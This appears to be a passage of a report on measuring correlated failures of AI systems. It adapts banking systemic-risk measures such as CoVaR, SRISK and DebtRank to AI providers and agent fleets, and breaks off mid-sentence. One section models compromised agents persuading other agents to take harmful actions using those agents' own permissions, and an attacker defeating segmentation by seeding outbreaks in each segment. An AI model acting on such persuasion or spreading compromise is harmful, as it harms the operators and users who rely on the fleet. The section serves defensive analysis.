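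Multiple-choice tests have this problem by design. If 52 models picked at random among four options, the chance that all would be wrong would be 0.75<sup>52</sup>, or about one in three million. Kim and colleagues found that real models often choose the same wrong option, so their guesses aren't spread this evenly. Still, an all-fail rate of zero on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that any model knew the answers. Guessing also hides faulty keys, because a weak model may choose the wrong option that the key lists as correct. This could partly explain the contrast Chen saw in June between multiple-choice and open-ended tests.

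### The accuracy ceiling

The mathematical results in Chen's study don't depend on the grades. One result, explained earlier with three systems and eight cells, is that data on pairs do not determine the all-fail rate. Another limits what an operator can gain by combining models. A method that returns one of the models' answers is wrong whenever every model is wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the all-fail rate.

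The limit applies to a *router*, which sends each question to the model it expects to do best, to a vote, and to a *cascade*, which asks a cheap model first and passes the question to an expensive one if the first seems unsure. Compared with always using the best single model, the largest possible gain is

(failure rate of the best model) − β.

The gain was 16.4% − 5.2% = 11.2 percentage points on the June figures and is 1.2% − 0% = 1.2 points with the corrected grades. The correction raised the ceiling to 100%, but the gain shrank because the best model turned out to be nearly perfect on this test. The 1.2-point figure is subject to sampling error. Chen calculates with 95% confidence that the gain is at most 4.8 points, after allowing for the best of the 67 models having been picked on the same questions used to measure it.

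The ceiling does not apply to methods that can produce a new answer. For example, if the true value of a quantity is 100 and two models estimate it at 90 and 110, both are wrong but their average is right. Chen lists debate among the methods that the ceiling covers, but this is correct only if the debate ends with one of the answers already counted in β. A model that revises its answer after reading another's argument could reach a correct answer that no model gave at first.

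Operators usually fall well short of the ceiling, because reaching it requires knowing which model to trust on each question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives figures for 15 models on a test of Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the all-fail rate was only 1.6%. But a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

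Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study attributes this to shared misconceptions, often about an option that looks right but isn't. Chen's experience suggests a second possibility that needs to be ruled out, because an incorrect answer key would also make many models appear to choose the same wrong option. In that case, the vote would be right but marked wrong.

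### What an all-fail rate of zero leaves open

The corrected figures do not show that AI systems rarely fail together, partly because the pool is so large. A single correct model keeps a question out of the all-fail count, so an operator who uses three of the models could see all three fail on a question that is not counted because one of the other 64 answered it correctly.

The strongest models in a pool can often fail together even when the whole pool almost never does. In *FinGREAT* (2026), 44 models classified 483 passages from financial documents, and only two passages were misclassified by every model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate proprietary models, made 35 errors each. They shared 27 of those errors, compared with the two or three expected if they failed independently. When one was wrong, the other was also wrong 77% of the time, and their error correlation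 was 0.75. A company that uses one of these models to check the other would miss most of the mistakes.

That comparison needs the same caution as Chen's. *FinGREAT* allows a passage to have more than one acceptable label, which should reduce false failures. But the study does not determine whether the shared errors come from training data, the models' behaviour or ambiguous passages.

The result also depends on the choice of questions. After the audit, the best model in Chen's pool failed on only four of the 330 MATH-500 questions, so the models could all have failed together on at most four, however dependent their failures were. MATH-500 is public, and developers may have trained their models on its problems or very similar ones. Even for questions of exactly this kind, finding none that every model failed among 330 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

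On other tests from the same months, nearly all the leading models did badly. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI system must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, every frontier model tested by spring 2026 had scored below 1%, while humans had solved the same tasks. GPT-5.5, which was also in Chen's pool, scored 0.43%. These scores are not counts of failed games, so they can't be converted into an all-fail rate, and newer models have scored far higher. But they show that a model in a pool with no joint failures on school-style mathematics could also belong to a group that failed almost completely on another test.

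The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also examined the failures, which the June analysis of MATH-500 had not done. It reviewed 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, along with the models' written reasoning. Both models noticed the effects of single actions without working out how the whole game worked, and both mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. This is much better evidence of a shared weakness than two low scores would be, because a faulty grader could produce low scores but not the same misunderstanding in both models' reasoning.

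Finally, Chen measured whether models answer questions correctly under normal conditions, which leaves out many of the ways deployed systems fail together. Chen reached all 67 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the providers. An OpenRouter outage would have stopped any application using one of these models through it, but it would not have raised Chen's all-fail rate, because the count included only questions that every model had answered.

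## CoVaR and marginal expected shortfall

An outage at one AI provider does more damage if the provider its customers would switch to tends to have trouble on the same days. Economists measure this kind of dependence among banks with CoVaR, the value at risk of the whole banking system given that one bank is in distress. Marginal expected shortfall reverses the condition and measures how much one bank is expected to lose when the whole system is in trouble.

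No published study appears to compute CoVaR for the failures of AI systems. Economists have studied how adopting AI affects banks' CoVaR, but such studies measure only the banks' losses, so a model's wrong answers count only if they cost a bank money or move its share price. The AI figures in this section are therefore invented.

### CoVaR and ΔCoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, a paper they first circulated in 2008, define the measure by the equation

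Pr{X<sub>system</sub> ≤ CoVaR<sub>q</sub> | member A is in distress} = q,

where X<sub>system</sub> is the loss of the whole system. With q = 95%, the system's loss exceeds CoVaR on one in twenty of the occasions when A is in distress.

The definition allows any distress event, but Adrian and Brunnermeier usually choose a loss at or beyond bank A's own value at risk, which makes distress equally likely for every bank. If the same fixed loss counted as distress for all banks, a cautious bank could have a higher CoVaR simply because that loss would be more extreme for it.

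CoVaR is high for every member of a risky system, so Adrian and Brunnermeier subtract the value in ordinary times:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR (A in distress) − CoVaR (A in its median state).

Both terms are percentage losses, and their difference is multiplied by the bank's market value to compare banks of different sizes.

CoVaR depends on whose distress is taken as given. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm whose returns depend mostly on its own investments. A financial crisis would probably hurt the firm, but a bad week at the firm hardly changes the odds of a crisis. Its ΔCoVaR is therefore low, while its Exposure-ΔCoVaR, which reverses the condition, is high. A company that resells another firm's AI model could be in the same position. Suppose the model's developer has an outage on 1% of days, and the reseller fails on all of those days and on another 9% because of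 its own faults. The developer is then down on only 10% of the days when the reseller fails, even though every outage at the developer also takes down the reseller.

If a large bank is split into several identical smaller ones, each has the same CoVaR as the original, because when one is in distress, all of them are. Adrian and Brunnermeier want this property, since small banks with the same investments can be "systemic as a herd" even if none of them could cause a crisis alone. Ten applications built on one AI model would each have the model's ΔCoVaR, so adding the ten values would count the same failure ten times.

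### Marginal expected shortfall, SRISK and the joint probability of distress

*Marginal expected shortfall* (MES) is a member's average loss when the system's loss is at or beyond its value at risk:

MES<sub>i</sub> = E[X<sub>i</sub> | X<sub>system</sub> ≥ VaR<sub>α</sub>(X<sub>system</sub>)].

*Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) based MES on the way a bank divides its total risk among its trading desks. The system's loss is the sum of its members' losses, so the members' MES values add up to the system's expected shortfall. Ten identical applications would each account for a tenth of it. MES is also easy to estimate for banks. The paper uses each firm's average return on the market's worst 5% of days. Combined with leverage, this average helped explain which firms did badly in the 2007–2009 crisis, while a firm's own volatility and expected shortfall explained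 little.

A bank can survive a large loss if it has enough capital. Brownlees and Engle (2011), in *Volatility, Correlation and Tails for Systemic Risk Measurement*, therefore combined MES with leverage in SRISK, the amount of capital a bank would be expected to lack in a crisis:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)W(1 − L).

Here D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its equity, L is the fraction of that equity it is expected to lose in a severe market decline, and k is its required ratio of capital to assets. A bank with debt of 90, equity of 10 and a required ratio of 8% needs capital of 8 in normal times, so it has more than enough. If a crisis halves its equity to 5, its assets fall to 95 and it needs capital of 7.6, so its SRISK is 2.6. Brownlees and Engle (2017) report in *SRISK* that the measure ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the top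 contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005.

A note from the Federal Reserve (2020) argues that SRISK is generally too low because it lets a surplus in one scenario offset a shortfall in another. If a bank would have a shortfall of 10 in one crisis and a surplus of 20 in another, equally likely crisis, its average shortfall is −5, which SRISK sets to zero. Counting the surplus as a shortfall of zero before averaging gives an average shortfall of 5.

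Nagaraj and Lee see no counterpart to bank capital for AI agents, but spare capacity may be a workable substitute in adapting SRISK. For a fleet like Waymo's, an analyst could estimate how many more remote agents it would need in a citywide blackout. The Federal Reserve's objection would still apply, since having idle agents during a mild blackout does not reduce the shortage during a severe one.

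The *joint probability of distress* is the probability that every bank in a group is in distress at the same time:

Pr{X<sub>1</sub> ≥ d<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> ≥ d<sub>2</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub> ≥ d<sub>n</sub>},

where d<sub>i</sub> is the loss at which bank i counts as distressed. It comes from work by the economists Miguel Segoviano and Charles Goodhart, who, as Acharya and colleagues explain, treat the banking sector as a portfolio of banks and use the prices of credit default swaps. These contracts insure a lender against a borrower's default, so their prices contain investors' estimates of how likely the default is. For AI systems, the joint probability of distress is the all-fail rate, and it has the same weakness in a large pool.

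### Two AI providers

Suppose that providers A and B each have a bad day 2% of the time, and that their bad days coincide on 1% of all days. A provider's users lose 10 on a bad day and 1 on any other day. The system consists of the users of both providers, so it loses 20 if both have a bad day, 11 if only one does, and 2 if neither does.

When A has a bad day, B has one too with probability 0.01 / 0.02 = 50%. The system then loses 20 half the time and 11 the other half, so the 95% CoVaR is 20. If the providers were independent, B would have a bad day on only 2% of A's bad days, and the 95% CoVaR would be 11. On A's normal days, B has a bad day at most 2% of the time, so the system's 95% value at risk is 2 in both cases. ΔCoVaR is therefore 20 − 2 = 18 with the overlap, and would be 11 − 2 = 9 if the providers were independent.

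| Measure | Overlapping bad days | Independent bad days |
|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk of the system | 2 | 2 |
| 95% CoVaR, given a bad day at A | 20 | 11 |
| 95% ΔCoVaR | 18 | 9 |
| Expected loss of the system, given a bad day at A | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| MES of A, on the system's worst 1% of days | 10 | 5.7 |
| Joint probability of distress | 1% | 0.04% |

The system's ordinary value at risk is the same in both columns because at least 95% of days are normal at both providers. All the other measures are higher when the bad days overlap.

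But the CoVaR figures show only whether c, the probability that B has a bad day when A does, is above or below 5%. The 95% CoVaR is 11 if c is below 5% and 20 if it is above.

| c | 95% CoVaR | Expected loss, given a bad day at A |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | 11.18 |
| 4% | 11 | 11.36 |
| 6% | 20 | 11.54 |
| 50% | 20 | 15.50 |
| 100% | 20 | 20.00 |

CoVaR almost doubles as c rises from 4% to 6%, even though the risk barely changes. It then stays the same all the way to c = 100%, while the risk increases enormously. The conditional expected loss is 11 + 9c, so it rises steadily. A 99% CoVaR still jumps, but at c = 1%, and it is 20 even for independent providers.

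Another option is the co-expected shortfall, or CoES, which averages the system's losses over the worst 5% of A's bad days. It is 14.6 for the independent providers and rises smoothly to its maximum of 20 at c = 5%.

The conditional expected loss also has a defect: in larger pools, it can fail to reveal a common shock. The two earlier pools of 20 systems, one with a common shock and one with smoothly varying difficulty, have the same failure rate and error correlation. Given that one particular system fails, the expected number of failures is about 5.4 in both pools. This expectation is one plus the sum of 19 pairwise probabilities, so it contains no information beyond the pairs. The 95% CoVaR, however, is 20 failed systems with the common shock and 13 without it. MES, the average share of systems failing in the worst 1% of cases, is 100% with the shock and 61% without it. The conditional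 expected loss is therefore the better measure with two providers, but with twenty systems it is not enough on its own.

### Estimating CoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier mainly use *quantile regression*. An ordinary regression line follows the average of the system's loss as A's loss changes. A quantile regression at the 95% level finds a line with about 5% of the observations above it, by penalising a point above the line 19 times as heavily as a point equally far below it. The fitted line is

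X<sub>system</sub> = a + bX<sub>A</sub>.

Substituting A's value at risk for X<sub>A</sub> gives CoVaR, and ΔCoVaR is b times the gap between A's value at risk and its median loss. In the example of the overlapping providers, the line passes through 2 at A's median loss of 1 and through 20 at its value at risk of 10. The slope b is therefore 2, and ΔCoVaR is 2 × (10 − 1) = 18, as before.

For banks, the data are weekly falls in share prices. Adrian and Brunnermeier use 1,823 American financial institutions between 1971 and 2013 and require at least 260 weeks of returns for each. Even the full period of 2,209 weeks contains only 22 weeks beyond the 99% level. The regression can still give an estimate because it assumes the same straight line describes ordinary and extreme weeks.

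If provider A's days are only good or bad, its good days can't be used to estimate what happens on its bad ones. If A has a bad day 2% of the time, it has about seven a year. With seven observations, the estimated 95% CoVaR is the largest of them, so it is 20 if B had trouble on at least one of those days. If the providers are independent, the estimate is 20 by chance in 13% of years. If B has trouble on 6% of A's bad days (c = 6%), the true CoVaR is 20, but the estimate is 11 in 65% of years.

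The regression can also include market conditions from the week before, such as volatility and credit spreads, so that CoVaR changes over time. But current conditions can mislead, because banks tend to take on more risk when markets are calm. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore built a forward version, which predicts later ΔCoVaR from a bank's size, its leverage and how much it relies on short-term funding. They found that the forward measure's value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR observed in the crisis. An AI version might use a provider's number of users and the share of them who have no fallback, but fitting it would require data from past crises.

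Analysts can also calculate CoVaR from a copula. Hakwa, Jäger-Ambrożewicz and Rüdiger (2012), in *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR*, derive a formula for the case where A's loss is exactly at its value at risk. They show that CoVaR then equals the system's value at risk at a different confidence level, and that this level depends only on the copula. For two normal losses with a correlation of 0.5, the 95% CoVaR is the system's 98.8% value at risk. Karimalis and Nomikos give similar formulas for several definitions of CoVaR and apply them to large European banks.

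The choice of copula can determine the result, as it can in the copula models of joint failure. Li and Joe (2026), in *Extreme Value Inference for CoVaR and Systemic Risk*, classify copulas by how the system's CoVaR behaves as A's distress becomes more extreme. For some, such as the Clayton copula for large losses, CoVaR moves ever further into the tail of the system's loss distribution. For others, such as the Frank copula, a symmetric family without tail dependence, it settles at a fixed level. The following table compares these two copulas at the same rank correlation (a Kendall's tau of one third). Each figure is the probability that the system's loss exceeds its 95% CoVaR on an average day, so a smaller figure means a higher CoVaR.

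| Distress at A | Clayton | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% of days | 0.26% | 1.6% |
| Worst 0.1% of days | 0.005% | 1.5% |

Li and Joe estimate CoVaR with a method that allows for either kind of behaviour, and apply it to sectors of the American economy.

Simulation suits banks whose portfolios are too complicated for a formula, but when losses vary continuously, A's simulated loss is never exactly equal to its value at risk. Huang and colleagues therefore split the simulated days into batches. With 100 days in a batch, they rank the days from A's smallest loss to its largest, take the 95th and record the system's loss on that day. They then estimate CoVaR as the 95% quantile of the losses recorded across all batches.

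The method leaves most of the simulated days unused, and its error shrinks only with the cube root of their number. Making the error ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many days, compared with 100 times for a typical simulation. Huang and colleagues also found a method whose error shrinks at the usual rate, but it requires losses to be quadratic functions of the underlying risk factors. For AI providers, the larger difficulty is writing a realistic simulation.

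### A loss at the threshold or beyond it

The original CoVaR conditions on a loss exactly equal to A's value at risk. Mainik and Schaanning (2014), in *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures*, show that this version can fall as the dependence between A and the system gets stronger. If both losses are normal with a mean of zero, the system's standard deviation is 1 and the correlation is ρ, the 95% CoVaR is

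1.645 × (ρ + √(1 − ρ²)).

CoVaR rises until ρ reaches 1/√2, or about 0.71, and then falls. Knowing A's loss raises the expected loss of the system (the first term) and reduces the remaining uncertainty (the second term). At high correlations the second effect is stronger. When the correlation is 1, the system's loss is known exactly and equals its ordinary value at risk, so CoVaR is the same as when A and the system are independent.

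| Correlation | CoVaR, A exactly at its 95% VaR | CoVaR, A at or beyond its 95% VaR | How often the system's loss exceeds the first figure when A is at or beyond its VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.70 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.80 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 2.81 | 100% |

As the last column shows, a bank supervisor who used the original version at a correlation of 0.9 would expect the system's loss to exceed CoVaR on one in twenty of A's distressed days, but the loss would exceed it on one in four. This happens because the original version conditions only on the mildest of those days.

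Conditioning on a loss at or beyond the value at risk solves the problem. Mainik and Schaanning prove that this version of CoVaR never falls when a copula is replaced by one that implies more dependence at every pair of thresholds. The same holds for MES. The change also makes estimation easier, because an analyst can use every day on which A was in distress and does not need batches.

Subtracting the median-state value, as Adrian and Brunnermeier do, removes the fall for normal losses but not for losses that follow the heavier-tailed t distribution.

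The original version of CoVaR can even be lower than the system's ordinary value at risk. Ortega-Jiménez, Pellerey and colleagues (2024), in *Probability Equivalent Level for CoVaR and VaR*, study how bad A's loss must be for the two measures to be equal. If the losses of A and the system are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the 95% CoVaR equals the 95% value at risk when A's loss is at about its 85th percentile. A loss at the 80th percentile is still worse than most, but CoVaR would then give a lower estimate of the system's risk than value at risk does. They suggest treating the level at which the measures are equal as an alert that ordinary value at risk has started to understate the danger.

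The two-provider example avoids this problem because a bad day has a positive probability. The problem would return if an analyst used daily error rates instead of bad days and conditioned on an error rate of exactly 10%.

### Cause, correlation and perverse scores

In the two-provider example, a ΔCoVaR of 18 could arise because A's customers overload B when they switch to it. It could also arise because both providers rent servers from the same company, which causes all the shared bad days. Moving B to other servers would help only in the second case. Adrian and Brunnermeier accept that ΔCoVaR combines spillovers and common exposure and does not identify causes. They see this as partly an advantage, since a group of similar banks is dangerous even if none of them spreads distress to another. But because the measure does not identify causes, they advise regulators not to use it as an explicit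 target or as a guide for setting taxes. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, by contrast, the best policy is a tax on each bank based partly on its expected capital shortfall in a systemic crisis.

A score based on CoVaR could also reward a provider for becoming less reliable. Suppose A starts having bad days 25% of the time, while B still has them 2% of the time and both still coincide on 1% of days. B now joins A on only 4% of A's bad days, so the 95% CoVaR falls from 20 to 11 and ΔCoVaR from 18 to 9. Yet the average daily loss of all users rises from 2.36 to 4.43. Adrian and Brunnermeier's rule of using an equally likely distress event for every member would prevent this if some of A's bad days were worse than others. When they are all equally bad, an analyst can't pick out the worst 2% of days. A's MES, its expected loss on the system's worst 5% of days, correctly rises from 4.6 to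 9.7.

Another objection is that these measures mostly repackage ordinary market risk. When losses are normally distributed, ΔCoVaR is the correlation between A and the system multiplied by the system's standard deviation and a constant. Mainik and Schaanning point out that this is essentially the same information as a stock's *beta*, the standard measure of how strongly its price moves with the market. ΔCoVaR also doesn't depend on how volatile A is, so two banks with the same correlation get the same score even if one is far riskier. Acharya and colleagues answer the objection for MES with evidence from the crisis, in which beta explained less than their own measures did.

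The objection is stronger for a pair of AI systems with simple pass-or-fail records. If both have failure rate p and error correlation ρ, the probability that one fails when the other does is

c = p + ρ(1 − p).

In the two-provider example, p is 2%, ρ is 0.49 and c is 50%. CoVaR shows only whether c is above or below 5%, so it contains less information than the failure rate and error correlation used to calculate c. It can add information only when the pool is larger, as with the two pools of 20, or when losses vary in severity.

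### The missing market price

A bank's share price produces a gain or loss every trading day, including days when nothing goes wrong. Quantile regression depends on these ordinary days to fit its line. An AI failure log may contain long stretches without failures, and those stretches do not show how close a system came to failing.

Share prices also reflect investors' expectations. If investors think a bank's mortgages may go bad, its share price can fall long before the bank records a loss, which may help explain why MES had some predictive power before the crisis. A failure log contains only failures that have already happened, so it gives no warning of a weakness that a provider's customers have not yet encountered.

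Prices are public and in dollars, so outsiders can calculate CoVaR for any listed bank and compare the results. An AI provider might keep its failure logs private and define failure differently from its competitors. SRISK needs the market value of a firm's equity, and Segoviano and Goodhart's method needs the price of insurance against the firm's default. Neither input has an obvious counterpart for the failure of a model.

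The share price of a company that develops AI is a poor measure of whether its systems are failing. Alphabet's share price depends on advertising, competition and interest rates as well as on how well its models work, and it might not move at all if those models gave wrong answers for a day. An AI company can also lose value because a competitor releases a better model, even when its own systems are working perfectly.

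Some researchers distrust market data even for financial firms. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) criticise SRISK for relying on share prices that nobody has checked thoroughly against firms' accounts. They propose a measure based on financial statements and illustrate it with a life insurer, a property insurer and an investment bank. A similar measure for AI would need each provider to report how many requests failed each day, how severe the failures were and which outside services it depended on. Analysts could then calculate CoVaR and MES directly from users' losses, but they would have far fewer bad days than daily reports to work with.

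## Contagion and network measures

An AI provider that reported its failures could also report which outside services it depends on. CoVaR and marginal expected shortfall would not use that information, because they measure only how often losses coincide. Network measures trace how one failure spreads along the links between systems, so they can estimate the damage from a failure that has never happened if the analyst knows how strong each link is.

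### Clearing payments between banks

In 2001 the economists Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published a model of what banks can pay when they owe one another money. Each bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Bank i therefore pays

p<sub>i</sub> = min(d<sub>i</sub>, e<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>ji</sub> p<sub>j</sub>),

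where d<sub>i</sub> is its total debt, e<sub>i</sub> is what it owns outside the network, and π<sub>ji</sub> is the share of bank j's debt that j owes to i. Payments appear on both sides of the equation because what a bank can pay depends on what it receives. To solve it, an analyst can assume that every bank pays in full, lower the payments of those that can't, and repeat until nothing changes.

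Suppose A owes B 100 but has only 40, while B has 30 of its own and owes C 80. A pays 40, which gives B 70, and B pays all of it to C. Of the 60 that A fails to pay, B loses the 50 it would have kept after paying C, and C loses the other 10.

The accounts always balance in this way, so A's default can never cost the other banks more than A owed. The harm from an AI system's wrong answer has no such limit. An agent that misreads an invoice may cause another agent to pay out far more than the first agent's work was worth. In the model, a weakened bank also does no harm as long as it can still pay its debts, whereas an AI system can harm the systems that use its answers when those answers get worse, even if it has not failed completely.

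### DebtRank

Stefano Battiston and colleagues proposed DebtRank in 2012 to account for distress short of default. Each bank has a distress level h between 0 (unharmed) and 1 (failed). The weight W<sub>ij</sub> is the fraction of bank j's equity that the failure of bank i would destroy, capped at 1. If j has equity of 10 and has lent 6 to i, the weight is 0.6. Each bank also has a value v<sub>i</sub>, its share of the network's total value.

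The calculation runs in rounds. At the start, the failed bank has a distress level of 1 and is active. In each round, every active bank passes distress to the banks it has links to:

h<sub>j</sub>(t) = min{1, h<sub>j</sub>(t − 1) + Σ<sub>active i</sub> W<sub>ij</sub> h<sub>i</sub>(t − 1)}.

A bank that has passed on its distress becomes inactive for good, and a bank in distress for the first time becomes active. When no active banks remain, DebtRank is the value lost beyond the initial failure:

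DebtRank = Σ<sub>j</sub> h<sub>j</sub>(end) v<sub>j</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> h<sub>j</sub>(start) v<sub>j</sub>.

In an example with three AI systems, A feeds B with weight 0.6 and C with weight 0.2, and B feeds C with weight 0.5. A carries 20% of the total value, B 30% and C 50%.

| Round | Distress of A | Distress of B | Distress of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
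| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 |

A's failure causes a loss of 0.6 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 43% of the total value, beyond A's own 20%. The same calculation gives 25% for B and zero for C. The smallest system, A, does the most damage to the others and the largest, C, does none, so an operator who set priorities by size alone would wrongly protect C first.

For AI systems, a link's weight could be the fraction of system B's work that becomes useless when system A fails. An operator can measure it by giving B faulty input in a test. If B normally completes 95 of 100 tasks but only 38 with the faulty input, the weight is (95 − 38) / 95 = 0.6.

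How much a fault in A harms B depends on the kind of fault. If A stops responding, B may detect this immediately and switch to a substitute, but a plausible wrong answer may go undetected. A total outage at A could therefore do less harm than a slight decline in the quality of its output. DebtRank can't represent this because it makes the harm proportional to A's distress.

The rule that each system passes on distress only once keeps a failure from going round a loop forever, but it also leaves some damage uncounted. Suppose C feeds a fourth system, D, with weight 0.4. C becomes active in round 1 with a distress of 0.2, so it passes 0.08 to D and then passes on nothing more. The further 0.3 that C receives from B never reaches D. Later versions of the method pass on every increase in distress, which would bring D's distress to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

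DebtRank also reports a single expected figure. If the weights are probabilities that one failure causes another, independently for each link, then C fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%, and the expected loss beyond A is 40% instead of 43%. But when A fails, nothing else fails 32% of the time, and both B and C fail 36% of the time, losing 80% of the total value. A reserve that covers a 40% loss would be too small in more than a third of cases.

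### The branching number

For a fleet of thousands of agents, nobody is likely to know the weight of every link. The *branching number* R needs much less information. It is the mean number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Those R failures cause R² more on average, then R³, and so on, so if R is below 1 the expected size of the whole cascade is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

This is 5 failures at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. An estimate of R that is slightly too low can therefore miss most of the failures.

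Cascade sizes are also distributed very unevenly around the average. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. At R = 0.95, 39% of cascades end with the first failure, although the average size is 20 and the standard deviation is 87. An operator could see dozens of harmless incidents and wrongly conclude that failures in the fleet don't spread.

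Where systems differ, feedback between them matters more than the average link. In the three-system example, nothing feeds back into A, so the cascade from A's failure has to stop, after an average of 2.1 failures including A's own. If C's output also went to A, and C's failure always made A fail again, the average would double to 4.2, counting repeat failures. The *spectral radius* of such a network, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of weights, has to stay below 1. In this example it is zero without the feedback link and 0.77 with it.

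Nagaraj and Lee work out what happens above the threshold in a large fleet. Each agent has random links to c others on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability q, so R = cq. Below R = 1, an outbreak reaches only a handful of agents however large the fleet is. Above it, an outbreak can reach a share S of the whole fleet, where

S = 1 − e<sup>−RS</sup>.

The share S is 31% at R = 1.2, 64% at R = 1.6 and 80% at R = 2. S is also the probability that a randomly chosen first failure starts a large outbreak, so at R = 1.2 about two-thirds of first failures don't start one.

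Dividing the fleet into isolated segments limits an outbreak, but the paper gives two different accounts of how. In the chapter on fleets, R stays the same inside each segment, so at R = 2 four segments limit an outbreak to a quarter of 80%, or 20% of the fleet. In the chapter on continuous time, four segments divide R by four, to 0.5, which makes a large outbreak impossible. The accounts differ because R stays at 2 if agents replace their severed links with new ones inside their own segment, and falls to 0.5 if they don't. An operator who segments a fleet should therefore check how many links each agent has afterwards. If R stays at 2, an attacker can exceed the 20% limit by starting an outbreak in every segment.

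Agents can also spread a failure by persuading each other. Nagaraj and Lee model this with a second set of links between agents that can send each other text. A compromised agent can use these links to persuade another to take the harmful action with the second agent's own legitimate permissions. If a persuaded agent can then spread the problem by both routes, the two branching numbers add up. A fleet with a branching number of 0.8 on its technical links is below the threshold on those links alone, but another 0.4 from persuasion brings the total to 1.2 and exposes 31% of the fleet. If a persuaded agent can pass on only the persuasion, the larger of the two numbers determines whether the failure spreads, and the same fleet stays below the threshold. Isolating credentials and tools does little to stop persuasion. Nagaraj and Lee suggest restricting which agents can address one another and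 ensuring that a request from another agent never carries the authority of the receiving agent's own principal.

### Cascades in time

The branching number counts failures but ignores when they happen. A *Hawkes process*, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, adds the timing. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. In its simplest form, failures arrive at the rate

λ(t) = μ + R Σ<sub>i</sub> g(t − t<sub>i</sub>),

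where μ is the rate at which failures start by themselves, the t<sub>i</sub> are the times of past failures, and g describes how the effect of a failure fades. The total area under g is 1, so each failure directly causes R others on average, as before.

The long-run failure rate is μ / (1 − R), where μ is the rate of failures that start by themselves and R is the average number of further failures each failure directly causes. If two failures a day start by themselves and R is 0.8, the fleet will average ten a day, eight of them caused by earlier failures. A higher R also makes the extra failures after a burst last longer. If the effect of a failure fades exponentially with a mean delay of one hour, they die away over about 5 hours at R = 0.8 and about 20 hours at R = 0.95.

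Nagaraj and Lee use a version with a separate rate for every agent and a matrix of branching numbers, whose spectral radius must again be below 1. In this model a failure can only make further failures more likely, but real operators also react to failures, which can make further ones less likely. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended its service less than an hour after its cars' requests for confirmation surged. A model fitted only to the period before the suspension would have missed its effect.

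A more serious problem is that, when fitted to data, the process attributes clusters of failures to contagion unless the analyst lets μ vary. If a shared supplier has problems for an hour and sixty systems fail independently during that time, a model with a constant μ will treat most of the failures as consequences of the first few. In the extreme case, where the model attributes 59 failures to the first one, the estimate of R would be 59/60, or 0.98, when the true value is zero.

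### Users and providers in two layers

Many financial networks have two layers, with institutions on one side and the assets they hold on the other. Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2025), in *Measuring risk contagion in financial networks with CoVaR*, write the institutions' losses as

X = AZ,

where Z lists the losses on the assets and the matrix A records how heavily each asset's loss weighs on each institution. An entry is zero if the institution doesn't hold the asset. The links can be fixed or random, and the asset losses have heavy tails.

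For AI, companies that use AI take the place of the institutions, and the models they buy take the place of the assets. Suppose a hospital uses only provider 1, a retailer uses only provider 2, and an insurer divides its work equally between them. Each provider independently fails on 2% of days. When a provider fails, a company loses 10 if it relies on that provider for all its work and 5 if it relies on it for half. A company is in distress if it loses anything.

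| Company | 95% value at risk | 95% CoVaR, hospital in distress | 95% CoVaR, insurer in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0 | – | 10 |
| Insurer | 0 | 5 | – |
| Retailer | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The insurer's distress is evidence of greater risk at both of the other companies, although the insurer has no dealings with either. CoVaR here is one company's value at risk given another's distress, and all of the dependence between companies comes from the matrix.

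In the same example, spreading work across providers can also make joint failure more likely. Suppose the hospital and the retailer both split their work between the two providers, as the insurer does. If each can cope with losing half its AI capacity, each fails on only 0.04% of days instead of 2%. If neither can, each fails on 3.96% of days, and always on the same days as the other, so the probability that both fail on a given day rises 99-fold, from 0.04% to 3.96%.

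Providers' losses will rarely be independent. Das and Fasen-Hartmann show that CoVaR in the extreme tail depends on both the network and the dependence between the assets. They focus on assets whose tail-dependence coefficient is zero, as under a Gaussian copula, and introduce an *extreme CoVaR index* to measure the dependence that remains. The index is roughly the CoVaR counterpart of the coefficient η for tail dependence.

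The equation X = AZ contains no contagion in the sense of one institution's failure causing another's, despite the paper's title. Losses pass only from assets to institutions, so the institutions' losses are dependent only through common exposure. An analyst could add contagion by modeling how customers react to failures. If the hospital switches to provider 2 whenever provider 1 fails, its requests may overload provider 2 and bring down the retailer.

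### The loss that a shared model leaves

Pooling many agents does not average out the risk of a shared model, and Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much remains. In their model, the harm from agent k is a common shock that hits every agent plus a part of its own. The shock has size M and probability p, and the average of the agents' own harm is μ. If p is at most 1 − τ, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent at level τ approaches

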